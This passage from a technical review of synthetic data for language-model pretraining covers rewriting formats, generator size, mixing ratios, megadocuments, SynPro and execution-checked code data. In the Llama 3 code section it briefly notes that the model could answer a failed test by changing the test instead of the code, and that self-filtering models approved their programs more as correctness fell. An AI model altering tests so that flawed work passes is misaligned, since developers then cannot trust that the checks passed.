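| Summaries + organic pages | 13.01 |
| FineWeb's best-rated pages, organic only | 11.82 |
| Extracted knowledge (*Nemotron-CC*) + organic pages | 11.81 |

Formats that impose a structure on the page did best, and plain paraphrase did not match DCLM, the strongest organic crawl. The continuation and summary prompts came from the *BeyondWeb* paper, but DatologyAI used them there as simple comparisons, so their scores are weak evidence about the full BeyondWeb recipe.

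DCLM is a demanding baseline, but these students were trained half on FineWeb's best-rated pages and half on rewrites of such pages. Compared with the original pages, nearly every format helped, and word problems added 3.5 points. That gain is too large to be chance, because in 72 further runs the average score varied by less than half a point between random seeds. In those runs, adding tables written by a better generator raised the average by about 5 points for students of 0.5 to 6.2 billion parameters.

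The advantage disappeared when both halves came from DCLM. Students trained on DCLM pages and tutorials made from DCLM pages scored 13.69, just below the 13.77 for DCLM alone. Tutorials made from DCLM and mixed with FineWeb's best-rated pages scored 14.77. Some of the benefit may therefore come from combining two crawls, but the study reports no student trained on both crawls without rewriting. Tutorials were the weakest of the four new formats, so word problems might still have improved on DCLM alone.

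When tutorials made from FineWeb's worst-rated pages replaced half of the best-rated pages, the score rose from 11.82 to 12.99. This supports REWIRE's premise that discarded pages contain useful material.

### Does a larger generator help?

Nguyen and colleagues chose a generator with 70 billion parameters because REWIRE relies on the generator's knowledge and reasoning to fill gaps in a page. Their main results use only this generator, so they do not show that it needed to be that large. Niklaus and colleagues tested the effect of generator size directly, using the word-problem format and five sizes of Gemma 3.

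| Generator size | Average score | SQuAD (reading) | GSM8k (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 13.80 | 44.42 | 10.60 |
| 1 billion | 15.31 | 53.81 | 12.36 |
| 4 billion | 15.06 | 46.03 | 13.51 |
| 12 billion | 14.68 | 43.39 | 13.96 |
| 27 billion | 14.76 | 42.08 | 14.30 |

They conclude that increasing generator size stops helping at about a billion parameters. The average scores support this, but arithmetic improved with every increase in size. The larger generators had lower averages mainly because of SQuAD, which alone put the 27-billion-parameter model about one point behind the 1-billion one. Without that benchmark, the largest generator would have scored slightly higher. Students of 6.2 billion parameters showed the same plateau, scoring 16.85 with the 1-billion generator, 17.06 with the 12-billion one and 16.69 with the 27-billion one.

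REWIRE's instruction was a partial exception. With it, the average score rose from 13.73 for the 1-billion-parameter generator to 14.58 for the 4-billion one, then fell to 14.24 at 27 billion. A task with several reasoning steps probably needs a somewhat more capable model. Niklaus and colleagues ran this test on good pages, whereas REWIRE was designed for mediocre ones. They did compare generators of 1 and 12 billion parameters on the worst-rated pages with four simpler instructions, and the larger one did better only with the tutorial instruction.

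Other teams also found a plateau, though not at the same size. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, a Llama 3 generator with 8 billion parameters was better than one with 3 billion, but increasing the size to 70 billion brought no further improvement. *BeyondWeb* reports student scores of 47.3, 48.8 and 49.2 for generators of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. In *RePro* (2025), a small model trained to rewrite faithfully produced larger gains than REWIRE.

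Niklaus and colleagues estimate that REWIRE's 400 billion tokens took about 352,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors. Their own released collection, FinePhrase, has 486 billion tokens and took about 14,700 hours. This difference makes the larger generator hard to justify unless a developer cares most about arithmetic.

### What the rewrites lose

In every format, students trained only on rewrites did worse than students trained on the half-and-half mixture. The table also gives scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense.

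| Format | Average, rewrites only | Average, mixed | HellaSwag, rewrites only | HellaSwag, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 15.20 | 15.31 | 6.99 | 7.68 |
| Frequently asked questions | 13.12 | 14.45 | 6.63 | 7.70 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 | 6.05 | 7.38 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 | 6.39 | 7.71 |

Niklaus and colleagues attribute the benefit of mixing in organic pages mainly to recovered common sense, but their detailed scores suggest that this is a small part of it. Half of the two-point gain for tutorials came from SQuAD, and most of the gain for tables came from two tests of answering questions from tables and general knowledge. Rewriting did lower scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Students trained only on the organic text that the generator rewrote scored 7.51. Students trained on the rewritten text scored between half a point and a point and a half lower in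 all four formats, and adding organic pages back recovered the loss.

Students trained on DCLM scored 9.25 on HellaSwag, well above those trained on any of the mixtures. Most of this gap comes from filtering web pages for educational value, rather than from the synthetic data. Students trained on FineWeb's worst-rated pages, which teach little about science or history, scored 8.95, far better than those trained on the best-rated pages. When Niklaus and colleagues mixed tutorials with the worst-rated pages instead, the student's HellaSwag score rose from 7.71 to 8.75, while its average score fell only from 14.30 to 13.61. The filter removes conversations about ordinary life, and no instruction to the generator can restore them.

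Direct measurements of the text also show a modest narrowing. Nguyen and colleagues counted distinct pairs of adjacent words in equal amounts of text. Organic pages had the most, REWIRE's rewrites had slightly fewer, and question-and-answer pairs and extracted knowledge had fewer still. None of these teams measured how varied the students' own writing was, where a habit of the generator would be easiest to notice.

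### Template collapse

A generator can also follow its instructions too uniformly. Niklaus and colleagues found the template collapse described earlier, in which 7,619 of Qwen 3's 10,000 word problems opened with "Problem:", when they compared six families of small generators. The student scores below are averages over all four new formats, and the other columns describe only the word problems.

| Generator | Student score | Distinct openings | Outputs without a single digit | Correct equations |
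|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 16.55 | 1,897 | 23.0% | 57.3% |
| Falcon 3 | 15.54 | 476 | 2.1% | 71.1% |
| Granite 3.1 | 14.87 | 1,627 | 1.9% | 61.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 14.79 | 1,041 | 0.7% | 71.6% |
| Gemma 3 | 14.72 | 1,857 | 7.7% | 68.1% |
| Qwen 3 | 14.49 | 40 | 0.1% | 78.9% |

Qwen 3 followed instructions most closely and was the most accurate generator, but the models trained on its output performed worst. SmolLM2 often didn't produce the word problem the prompt requested. Among 1,000 outputs examined more closely, every one from Qwen 3 had a separate problem and solution, while only 68 percent of SmolLM2's contained a complete solution. SmolLM2's outputs also ranged from 4 to 4,000 tokens, compared with 100 to 2,600 for Qwen 3.

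Niklaus and colleagues conclude that the variety of a generator's output matters more than how closely it follows instructions. The two extremes fit this well, but the generators between them do not. Falcon 3 had few distinct openings and came second, while Gemma 3 had almost as many as SmolLM2 and came fifth. Across their outputs, the correlation between rigid formatting and student performance was weak (−0.29). SmolLM2 had another advantage because its developers had trained it on rewriting tasks. More than half of its lead over Qwen 3 came from the SQuAD benchmark.

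The word "Problem:" does little harm in itself. It takes up a token or two, and a student model soon learns to predict it, after which seeing it again teaches the model nothing more. But a generator with 40 openings may also have few ways of setting up a problem or explaining a step. Repeated openings are a good warning sign because they are easy to count, but a developer would still need to check the rest of the text.

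### A best share of 30 percent, or of 70

Niklaus and colleagues also varied the mixing fraction from 10 to 90 percent, using SmolLM2 and averaging over the four formats.

| Share of rewritten text | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 11.82 |
| 10% | 15.1 |
| 30% | 15.8 |
| 50% | 16.4 |
| 60% | 16.8 |
| 70% | 16.7 |
| 80% | 16.8 |
| 90% | 16.7 |

Niklaus and colleagues got their best results with 60 to 80 percent rewritten text, about twice the 30 percent that the Meta researchers recommend. The Meta researchers measured loss on held-out text, which depends on how well a student predicts ordinary prose, including its less tidy parts, so organic text remains valuable. Niklaus and colleagues measured benchmark accuracy, which depends on answering questions, and rewritten text supplies those in quantity. Their organic text had also passed a strict filter, while Meta's was unfiltered. Which figure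 is more useful to a developer depends on what the model is for.

### Useful data or practice for the test

The first row of rewrites in that table is the most suspicious, because replacing a tenth of the organic text produced about two thirds of the whole gain. Two billion tokens of word problems and tables can hardly teach a student model that much about the world, but they could teach it how a question, a passage and an answer fit together. Niklaus and colleagues' own warning about benchmark formats applies here, because about 0.9 of the 1.54 points by which word problems beat DCLM came from SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about passages.

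REWIRE's experiments contain a cleaner example. Student models with 3 billion parameters scored 0.380 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, when trained on *Nemotron-CC*'s question-and-answer data, and 0.251 when trained only on organic text. Their averages across 22 tests were almost identical, at 0.363 and 0.362 respectively. Nguyen and colleagues think the question-and-answer data likely helped so much more on MMLU because it shares the exam's format.

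Leaked test questions do not explain the FinePhrase results. Niklaus and colleagues searched for ten-word sequences shared with the benchmarks and flagged 735 documents per billion tokens in their rewrites, compared with 841 in the original pages. REWIRE's data had about 1,900, mostly matches with HellaSwag and PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge. Yet a model trained on that data did worse on both tests than one trained on DCLM. However, this kind of search cannot detect whether training data shares a benchmark's format.

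Two results suggest that format explains only part of the gain from rewriting. Tutorials contain step-by-step instructions rather than exam questions, but adding them raised the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 17.31 to 21.34, and the SQuAD score from 34.54 to 45.49. DatologyAI also tested format with organic text alone, by raising the share of naturally conversational pages, such as forums and customer support, from under 4 percent to 50 percent. The average score rose by 0.9 points, nearly all of it by the time the share reached 20 percent. The company's rewrites had raised the average by almost 5 points over repeated organic text, so familiarity with questions and answers probably accounts for a minority of that gain. The rest more likely comes from text that states its content clearly and densely. This helps a small student model on a short training run, but the advantage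 may shrink for a model trained on trillions of tokens.

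## Making a fixed body of text go further

A student's loss on organic text it has never seen is the most direct test of whether synthetic data widens what a model learns, because practice with a benchmark's format is unlikely to lower it. In their megadocument study, Kim and colleagues fixed the organic training text at 200 million tokens, trained the students with as much computing power as they could benefit from, and measured how much rewriting that text lowered the loss.

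### Thirty-two versions of each page

The 200 million tokens came from 164,000 pages of DCLM, and each student had 300 million parameters. By a common rule of thumb, 20 tokens per parameter, a model that size needs 6 billion tokens, so the students had very little text for their size. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rewrote every page in the style of Wikipedia up to 32 times, at a temperature of 1. The rewrites averaged 708 tokens and the original pages 1,243.

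The students were trained on two streams of text, one containing only the organic pages and the other containing the rewrites and another copy of each page. They did best when three quarters of their training sequences came from the second stream. With 32 rewrites of each page, loss on unseen web text fell from 3.55 to 3.41, where it seemed to level off, and accuracy on three benchmarks rose by 5 percent. The rewrites were all encyclopedia prose, unlike the unseen web text, so the students cannot have improved by learning the style of the test.

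Kim and colleagues convert the gain into extra data with a formula fitted to earlier runs:

loss = 1.30/D^0.23 + 1.89,

where D is the number of organic tokens in billions. A loss of 3.55 corresponds to about 345 million tokens and a loss of 3.41 to about 507 million. The ratio, 1.48 by their unrounded figures, is what they call data efficiency. (The baseline counts for more than its 200 million tokens because it used stronger regularisation than the runs behind the formula.)

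The generator wrote 3.7 billion tokens, which were about as useful for training as 96 million new organic tokens, or one organic token for every 39 generated. At that ratio, generating text makes sense only for a developer who cannot get the organic tokens.

### Megadocuments

Ordinary rewriting shuffles the 32 versions of a page in with the rest of the training data, so two of them rarely appear together. In stitched rephrasing, Kim and colleagues joined all the versions of a page end to end, with the original last, making a document of about 24,000 tokens. The student models could process only 4,096 tokens at a time, but that is enough to hold several versions as context for predicting the next one.

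Putting the original after its rewrites worked slightly better than putting it first. A rewrite usually has less detail than its source, so predicting the source from the rewrites is the harder task. Kim and colleagues connect this result to the chess experiment by Finzi and colleagues, in which a model learned more when the moves and board came in the harder order.

Their other construction, latent thoughts, lengthens the page itself. They cut a page into 33 equal pieces and gave the generator the text before and after each of the 32 cuts. The generator wrote the background knowledge and reasoning that lead from one side to the other, and they inserted this at the cut. On the invented page about Hobday's mill, the thought placed just before "last tour is 4" might be that the mill shuts at 5 and a tour takes about an hour. The page doesn't give the length of a tour, so the generator would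 have supplied that itself.

| Construction, 32 generations per page | Synthetic tokens per page | Data efficiency | Benchmark gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled rewrites | 22,700 | 1.48× | 5% |
| Stitched rewrites | 22,700 | 1.64× | 6% |
| Latent thoughts | 13,600 | 1.80× | 9% |

The megadocuments' lead grew with the number of generations, from 0.02 in loss at 4 per page to 0.07 at 32. Much of that growth came from longer training. With shuffled rewrites, the best students made 16 passes through the organic stream and trained on about 12.8 billion tokens in all. With megadocuments, they could make 32 passes and train on about 64 billion tokens before they began to overfit. When Kim and colleagues trained the megadocument students with the settings that suited shuffled rewrites, the megadocuments still led, but their lead no longer grew with the number of generations.

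The benefit also appeared on short unseen pages (621 tokens or fewer), and the best megadocument method beat shuffled rewrites by 0.24 in loss on Python code and 0.08 on Wikipedia. Much of the benefit depended on the students also reading the organic text. With two stitched rewrites per page, removing the organic stream raised the loss from 3.456 to 3.521, which eliminated about 70 percent of the improvement over the baseline.

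### Why a model's own text adds less

Adding text generated by a model to its original training data can also improve a new model of the same size. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens and had it generate new text without a prompt. They then trained a fresh model of the same size on the organic and synthetic text together. In this form of self-distillation, the student beat its teacher, with a loss of about 3.43 against 3.57. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, since the teacher had not extracted everything the organic text contained, but it is odd that the teacher's own output helped.

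The explanation they favour involves ensembles. Models trained on the same text from different random starting points each make some errors specific to their starting point. Averaging the predictions of K such models cancels part of these errors, and the loss above what an unlimited number of models would reach shrinks roughly as 1/K. In these experiments that limit is 3.34, so two models should reach about 3.46. The self-distilled student did about that well. On this account, the student had a different starting point from its teacher, so it learned some things from the organic text that the teacher had missed, and it learned the rest from the teacher's writing.

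The megadocument study tested whether self-distillation is just a low-compute way of averaging two models, in which case it should add nothing to an ensemble that already averages many. As the ensembles grew, self-distilled students approached a limit of 3.32 and ordinary students a limit of 3.31. Rewrites, stitched rewrites and latent thoughts all lowered the limit by at least 0.12, a gain that could not come from adding more retrained copies to the ensemble.

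Ensembles are still a strong alternative to rewriting. Averaging five models of 1.4 billion parameters did as well as the standard recipe would with 3.75 times the data, without an outside generator. Running five models takes a lot of compute, but when an ensemble of eight generated training text for a single student of 300 million parameters, the student kept 83 percent of the improvement.

Larger models helped here only because the researchers raised weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, to as much as 30 times its usual value. With the usual setting, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Chai and Xiong's finding that extra computing power can raise the loss may therefore depend partly on the strength of regularisation.

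Some of the benefit of synthetic text may also come from regularisation. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes ways to alter a fixed text without a generator, such as replacing random tokens or predicting the text from right to left. Each method delayed overfitting and lowered the loss on unseen text, and combining them helped more.

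Training on unprompted text can also do harm, or help only briefly. In *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026), students that trained on a fixed mixture of organic text and output from DistilGPT-2, a small, old model, did consistently worse on organic text than students that trained without the mixture. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-0.5B, a finished model, temporarily improved at reasoning, mathematics and code when it trained on text it had written without a prompt. That text was concentrated on what was already most probable under the model.

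### A generator that follows the student

Kim and colleagues wrote all their synthetic text in advance. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, instead let the generator change as the student learns. They gave each student about a tenth of the text its size calls for and ran a loop that they named SynPro:

1. The student trains on the organic text and all the synthetic text so far, until its loss on a separate reference set stops improving.
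2. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to raise a score, updates the generator to suit the student as it now stands.
3. The updated generator rewrites the whole corpus, and the new text joins the training set.

The student then continues from where it stopped. The gains ran out after three rounds. The two generators both start as OLMo2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion parameters. One rephrases pages, and the other turns them into questions and answers.

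The score combines three rewards. A small model called DataMan rates the text's quality on criteria such as coherence and focus. A rephrasing earns the faithfulness reward only if it is close to its source in meaning, keeps the source's structure and is at most 1.25 times as long. Questions and answers go to a classifier that Yu and Xiong trained on 10,000 judgements by a Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

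The third reward, influence, measures whether a text would teach the current student anything. The obvious method is to train the student on a candidate text x and see how far its loss on the reference set falls. To a first approximation, the fall is η(g_x · g_ref), where η is the step size and the two gradients, g_x and g_ref, are the directions in which the parameters would move to fit the text and the reference set. Swapping x and the reference set leaves that product unchanged. Yu and Xiong can therefore train the student once on the reference set and then score every candidate by how much easier it has become:

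influence = L(x | student) − L(x | student after training on the reference set),

where L is the loss. Over the rounds, this reward shifted the questions toward plain facts, whose share rose from 45 to 54 percent.

Yu and Xiong report results in effective tokens, the number of different organic tokens a model would need to train on once to reach the same accuracy.

| Student's parameters | Organic tokens available | Effective tokens, repetition | Effective tokens, SynPro | Ratio |
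|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.4 billion | 2.9 billion | 9.9 billion | 3.4 |
| 400 million | 0.8 billion | 6.6 billion | 34.1 billion | 5.2 |
| 400 million | 1.2 billion | 7.9 billion | 67.6 billion | 8.6 |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 15.5 billion | 57.4 billion | 3.7 |
| 2 billion | 4 billion | 21.8 billion | 73.9 billion | 3.4 |

The ratios are between 3.4 and 5.2 at the main settings, where the students had a tenth of the text they needed. The 8.6 comes from a side experiment with 15 percent, and it is fragile because the accuracy curve is almost flat at that end. There, 13 billion more organic tokens raised a student's average by only about a tenth of a point, so a small difference in accuracy corresponds to billions of effective tokens.

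Accuracy here is the average over nine benchmarks, and the results vary between them. In the last three rows, SynPro's students beat students trained on the same number of tokens without any repetition or rewriting, with the largest advantage on tests of factual and common-sense questions. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday continuations where rewriting had lowered scores in the experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, the students trained on all-organic text were ahead in every row, by 1.6 to 4.4 points. SynPro did score higher than repetition on HellaSwag, but nearly all of the gain came from the rephrased pages. Without them, the 400-million-parameter student scored 35.2, the same as with repetition.

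For the student with 1.1 billion parameters, SynPro lowered the loss on unseen text from 2.855 to 2.771 on DCLM, from 3.359 to 3.242 on C4, and from 2.923 to 2.772 on the Pile, which includes much besides web pages. The reductions were larger on C4 and the Pile, which the student had never trained on. RePro, which has neither the influence reward nor the repeated rounds, achieved about half of each reduction.

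### Checking for lost variety

Yu and Xiong looked for narrowing directly in the rewritten text. They used embeddings to group 500 pages and their rephrasings into eight clusters by meaning. When SynPro's generator rephrased the pages, 99.2 percent stayed in their original cluster, compared with 42.2 percent when the same model rephrased them before its reinforcement learning.

The difference shows how far a small untrained rewriter can depart from its source. But eight clusters divide the whole web very coarsely. A rewrite of the page about Hobday's mill could leave out the grandfather's 50 kilos, the jumper and the slang and still be grouped with pages about days out.

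The perplexity check is more sensitive. Yu and Xiong measured the perplexity of organic pages and rewrites using a model trained on 61.2 billion tokens of organic text. The untrained rewriter's output clustered at low perplexity, without the long tail of the organic pages. SynPro's output came much closer to the organic spread but was still narrower. They suggest that model-written text may have intrinsic traits that reduce variety, but leave the question open.

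A model that writes questions and answers from a text may invent facts that aren't in the source. The paper's classifier judged 96.1 percent of the trained generator's output faithful to its source, up from 34.8 percent before training. A generator trained without the faithfulness reward reached only 55 percent, and a student that learned from such a generator gained 2.1 times as many effective tokens as repetition gave, compared with 5.2 times with the reward.

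They also tried discarding each round's synthetic text when the next round's arrived, while keeping the organic text. The gain fell from 5.2 times to 2.8 times. This agrees with the accumulation experiments, although here the earlier synthetic text probably helped by adding variety, since the organic text was there to prevent collapse either way.

### Knowledge from outside the corpus

A serious objection to much of this evidence is that the gains may be distillation. Llama 3.1 8B learned from about 75,000 times as much text as the megadocument students had. When it rewrites a page, it can correct an error, complete a name or add a date, and the student's lower loss on other web pages may partly reflect those additions. If so, that part of the gain came from Llama's training data rather than from better use of the 200 million tokens.

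Kim and colleagues accept that they used an outside generator because they could not afford to train a capable one, and they offer several replies. They argue that if the gain came from the gap between generator and student, a stronger student should gain less. But when they trained students of 1.5 billion parameters on the same data, rewriting lowered the loss by at least 0.06 more than it had for the smaller students. This is weak evidence, because a larger student trained on the same 200 million tokens is still very far behind Llama and can store more of whatever information leaks through Llama's text.

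Their argument based on generator size is better. If students were absorbing the generator's knowledge, larger generators, which have more knowledge, should keep producing better students. Yet several teams, including Niklaus and colleagues, found that increasing the generator's size soon stops helping. Kim and colleagues conclude that rewriting may work like blurring and cropping images, which helps image classifiers without adding new facts.

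That argument applies much better to rephrasing than to latent thoughts. The prompt for the thoughts explicitly called for missing background knowledge, and Kim and colleagues say they are more concerned about distillation in that case. Latent thoughts also gave the largest gain of any construction.

The objection does not apply if a model improves by training on its own rewrites. In *Self-Improvement via Synthetic Data Augmentation*, Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct restate the articles behind QuALITY, a reading test, and then trained the same model on the restatements. Training on the original articles repeatedly, which total 1.3 million tokens, for up to 840 million tokens improved the model's accuracy on the test by at most 3.5 percent. The same amount of training on its own restatements improved it by 16.6 percent, and accuracy was still rising after hundreds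 of versions of each article.

The method worked less well for anatomy. When Kotha and colleagues tried it with *Gray's Anatomy* and the anatomy questions in MMLU, the textbook itself helped by at most 1.5 percent and the restatements by 3.0. Retrieval, which looks up relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, helped by 12.6 percent, so the textbook contained useful answers that the model had failed to learn. They suspect that restating works best when the questions were written about the documents being restated, as QuALITY's were.

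They also asked whether the improvement could compound, with each better model writing better restatements for the next, but it probably could not. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter generator with a 70-billion-parameter one added only 1.2 percent, and a generator that had first been trained on the articles did no better than one that had not.

Llama had already been trained on trillions of tokens before it was given the articles. A pretraining developer needs a generator that comes from the limited corpus itself. Yu and Xiong built such a generator for SynPro from their own 400-million-parameter student, at the point where repetition had stopped helping. It yielded 4.8 times as many effective tokens as repetition, compared with 5.2 times for the outside generator, so outside knowledge in the generator explains little of SynPro's result.

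The method still relied on outside data and models. To make the student follow instructions, the researchers first trained it on FLAN, a public collection of example tasks, which was also the reference set for the influence reward. DataMan and the faithfulness judges came from outside as well. Because these models produce scores rather than text, they can't easily pass on dates or names. But their scores reflect a judgement of what good text looks like, which is information from outside the corpus in the terms used by Li and colleagues.

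### Learning how documents relate

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, used neither an outside generator nor written instructions. They noticed that ordinary training treats every document as a separate sample, although many documents are about the same thing, such as a paper and the code that implements it, or a novel and its screenplay.

The method first finds pairs of similar documents in the training corpus. It then takes a model already trained on that corpus and trains it further on the pairs to predict the second document from the first. One document can have several partners, so the model learns a range of possible outputs. This model then reads documents from the corpus and writes a new one in response to each. Finally, a new model trains on the original and synthetic text together.

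Yang and colleagues describe the synthesizer's task in terms of a hidden concept c that the two documents share:

P(d₂ | d₁) = ∫ P(d₂ | c) P(c | d₁) dc.

To predict the second document, the model has to infer from the first what concept the two might share, and then what else people write about it. The researchers suggest that ordinary training misses this signal in the corpus.

Each student had 3 billion parameters and trained on 200 billion tokens. One trained on the same 10 billion organic tokens 20 times. Another trained on them 12.5 times, plus 75 billion synthetic tokens. A third, the oracle, trained on 200 billion different organic tokens. Replacing some of the repetition with synthetic text lowered perplexity on an unseen web collection from 5.74 to 5.21, about half of the oracle's improvement, and produced 42 percent of the oracle's gain in question answering.

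They repeated the comparison with a trillion training tokens and 50 billion distinct organic tokens. The student achieved a similar share of the oracle's gain in question answering, 48 percent, but its perplexity on the same web collection improved only from 4.51 to 4.49, while the oracle reached 4.39. With more organic text to begin with, the synthetic text improved the student's predictions of ordinary pages less.

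The synthesizer also introduced factual errors. One source page was a forum post whose writer complained that the baristas at Café Lestat could not make an excellent espresso. A new document generated from it called the baristas amazing and the café a stand-out. In the smaller experiment, an automated check found factual errors in 15.1 percent of synthetic documents and 1.8 percent of organic ones. In the larger experiment, the rate for synthetic documents was 8.7 percent. The synthetic documents were still varied, with near-duplicates hardly more common than in organic text.

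It is surprising that such text helps at all. The student model trains on the real forum post a dozen times, which may limit the worst inventions, and a false review still teaches it what people mention when they write about coffee shops. But this method is unlikely to improve a model's knowledge of rare facts, because the synthesizer has only a single mention of each to work from.

### A plateau, and a way past it

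Even faithful restatements eventually bring diminishing gains. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) returned to the QuALITY articles, most of them fiction, and compared four ways of turning them into synthetic text. Three write documents, and one writes questions with explained answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on up to 700 million tokens from each method. All four levelled off, with the best 4.6 percent behind simple retrieval. Using a generator with 70 billion parameters improved the document methods but barely changed the result for questions and answers, and performance still levelled off.

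Two changes overcame this limit. The first was to train on equal amounts of questions and documents. Accuracy then kept rising up to 700 million tokens and reached 67.0 percent, compared with 65.3 percent for retrieval. Han and colleagues think that documents mostly teach the facts, while questions also teach the model how to recall them. In support of this, unrelated questions about medical records also made the story documents more useful, though questions about the stories themselves helped more.

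The other change addressed narrowing. The generated documents differed in style but kept returning to the same few topics in each story, because the prompt didn't specify what to write about and the generator's output usually covered the same things. Han and colleagues added a clause to the prompt telling the generator to focus on a particular question about the story, with a different question each time. The documents became more varied in wording and meaning, and accuracy rose to 68.2 percent.

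Phi-1's developers had solved the same problem by specifying topics and audiences. In both cases the variety came from a list rather than from the generator's own sampling. Here a model also wrote the list, but it did so by reading the source, so the questions covered parts of the story that were missing from the earlier documents.

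## Code that is checked by running it

Developers can check code by running it, whereas no automatic check could establish whether the espresso at Café Lestat was any good, so the invented review stayed in the training data. A generator may write a sorting function that looks right but fails on an empty list, and running it on an empty list reveals the error. That result did not come from the generator, so in the terms that Li, Sun and Deng applied to the data processing inequality, it raises the ceiling on what the next model can learn.

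*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives an early account of how checking code by running it affects training. Meta's models with 8 and 70 billion parameters improved significantly after training on code from a larger model, which is ordinary distillation. But Meta found that training its largest model, with 405 billion parameters, on its own output was "not helpful (and can even degrade performance)". It then began running the code and trained only on dialogues that passed its checks. Meta presents this as the solution, but it does not compare scores with and without the checks.

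### From a snippet to a training example

Meta's pipeline produced about a million coding dialogues. Each began with a random snippet of existing code, and the model wrote a programming problem inspired by it. The snippets made the problems more varied than the model would probably have written without them, much as lists of topics added variety to phi-1's textbooks.

Suppose the snippet comes from a library's script for overdue books. The model might set this problem: given the number of days a book is late, return the fine in pence, at 20p a day up to a maximum of £5. The rest of the process would go like this:

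1. The model writes a solution and explains its reasoning in the comments. Its first attempt simply multiplies the days by 20.
2. A parser and a linter, which examine code without running it, look for syntax errors, undefined variables and poor style. They find none.
3. The model writes unit tests, which call the function and compare the result with an expected value. One of them expects 500 for a book 40 days late.
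4. The computer runs the tests in an isolated environment. The function returns 800, so the test fails.
5. The model gets the problem, the faulty code and the error message, and adds the missing maximum.
6. The code now passes every check, and the dialogue joins the training set.

About 20 percent of the solutions were wrong at first and passed after a correction like this one. Meta repeated the process over several rounds, using the improved model as the generator each time.

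The finished function still has a bug. It gives a fine of −40 pence when a reader returns a book two days early. A model that didn't account for books returned early in the function may well leave them out of the tests too, and then the error goes into the training data. Meta also let the model respond to a failed test by changing the test instead of the code, which is right when the test is wrong but can easily let bad code through. Meta says its checks only approximate correctness.

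### A thousand candidates

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 candidate solutions and 40 percent of them are right. Of the right ones, 90 percent pass the tests (the others fail because of a faulty test, for example), and so do 5 percent of the wrong ones. Then 360 right solutions and 30 wrong ones pass, so 92 percent of the solutions that pass are right. For someone who knew only that 40 percent of the candidates were right, each test result gives, on average, about 0.6 of the 0.97 bits of information needed to be certain whether a solution is right.

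If the tests are weaker and 30 percent of the wrong solutions pass, 540 candidates survive and only 67 percent of them are right. The result also depends on how hard the problems are. Suppose half of the 1,000 candidates answer easy problems, on which the generator is right 75 percent of the time, and half answer hard ones, on which it is right 5 percent of the time. The overall figures are the same as before, but 375 of the 400 correct candidates answer easy problems.

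| Problems | Candidates | Right before testing | Survivors | Right after testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 75% | 344 | 98% |
| Hard | 500 | 5% | 46 | 49% |
| All | 1,000 | 40% | 390 | 92% |

Hard problems made up half of the candidates but only 12 percent of the survivors, and about half of the surviving solutions to them are wrong. Meta also lost hard problems, using a different filter. For coding data that it could not easily run, it had earlier versions of Llama 3 grade correctness and style, and it kept only the examples with perfect scores. Benchmark results got worse at first, mainly because the filter had removed too many challenging examples. Meta solved this by revising the answers to the hardest problems until they passed.

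Testing also doesn't add variety among correct answers. If the generator solves a problem with a loop nine times out of ten and with recursion once, and both versions work, the solutions that pass have the same nine-to-one ratio. Variable names and comments don't affect test results, so the generator's habits in both remain in the training set.

Some checks are much weaker than tests. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) reports on four code models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, each trained for five rounds on programs that the models had written. One version kept only programs that Python could compile, which shows that the syntax is valid but not that the program solves the problem. For Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, this filter raised the share of runnable training programs in the fifth round from 33.4 to 89.8 percent. The model's HumanEval score still fell from 45.1 to 10.4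 percent, compared with a fall to 4.9 percent without a filter. All four models scored lower at the end than at the start with every filter.

Song and colleagues also had the models filter their own code. In the clearest case, the model's approval of its programs rose while their correctness fell. The researchers conclude that recursive training needs an outside check, but on a stricter version of HumanEval, self-filtering gave the best final score for three of the four models. Neither kind of filter tested whether a program did what it was supposed to do, so the experiment gives little evidence of how much good tests would have helped.

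*Chasing Shadows* (2025) used no filter. The researchers trained a model with half a billion parameters on 50,000 Python samples, used it to generate 50,000 replacements, and trained the next generation on those, for ten generations. They scored each generation's programs with the model trained on the original samples. On average, the programs became harder for that model to predict, and their scores spread out. This looks more like accumulating errors than convergence on a few standard programs, although the average could hide some of both.

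### Languages with little training data

Llama 3 wrote better Python and C++ than Typescript and PHP, which Meta attributed to having less training data for the less common languages. Meta had the model translate programs from common languages into less common ones, then checked the translations by parsing, compiling and running them. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, this significantly improved the model's results in those languages on MultiPL-E, a multi-language coding benchmark.

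Running code is a good way to check translations, because the original program can show what the translation should output for any input, so a developer does not have to rely on tests that the model thought of. The student also sees far more working PHP than the organic data contained. But the new programs solve problems that Python and C++ programmers had chosen to solve, and may follow Python's way of doing things. In Meta's published example, the PHP version keeps the Python function's name and goes through the same steps in the same order. A student trained on many such translations would learn correct PHP, but it might learn less about what PHP programmers use the language for.

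Running code is less useful for judging an explanation or a comment, so Meta used backtranslation for those. The model explained or documented a piece of real code, then reconstructed the code from that text alone, and Llama 3 rated how closely the result matched the original. This produced about 1.2 million of the 2.7 million synthetic coding examples in Llama 3's fine-tuning data. So a large part of the synthetic coding data depended on a model's judgement, though with real code as the reference.

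### Rewriting code without running it

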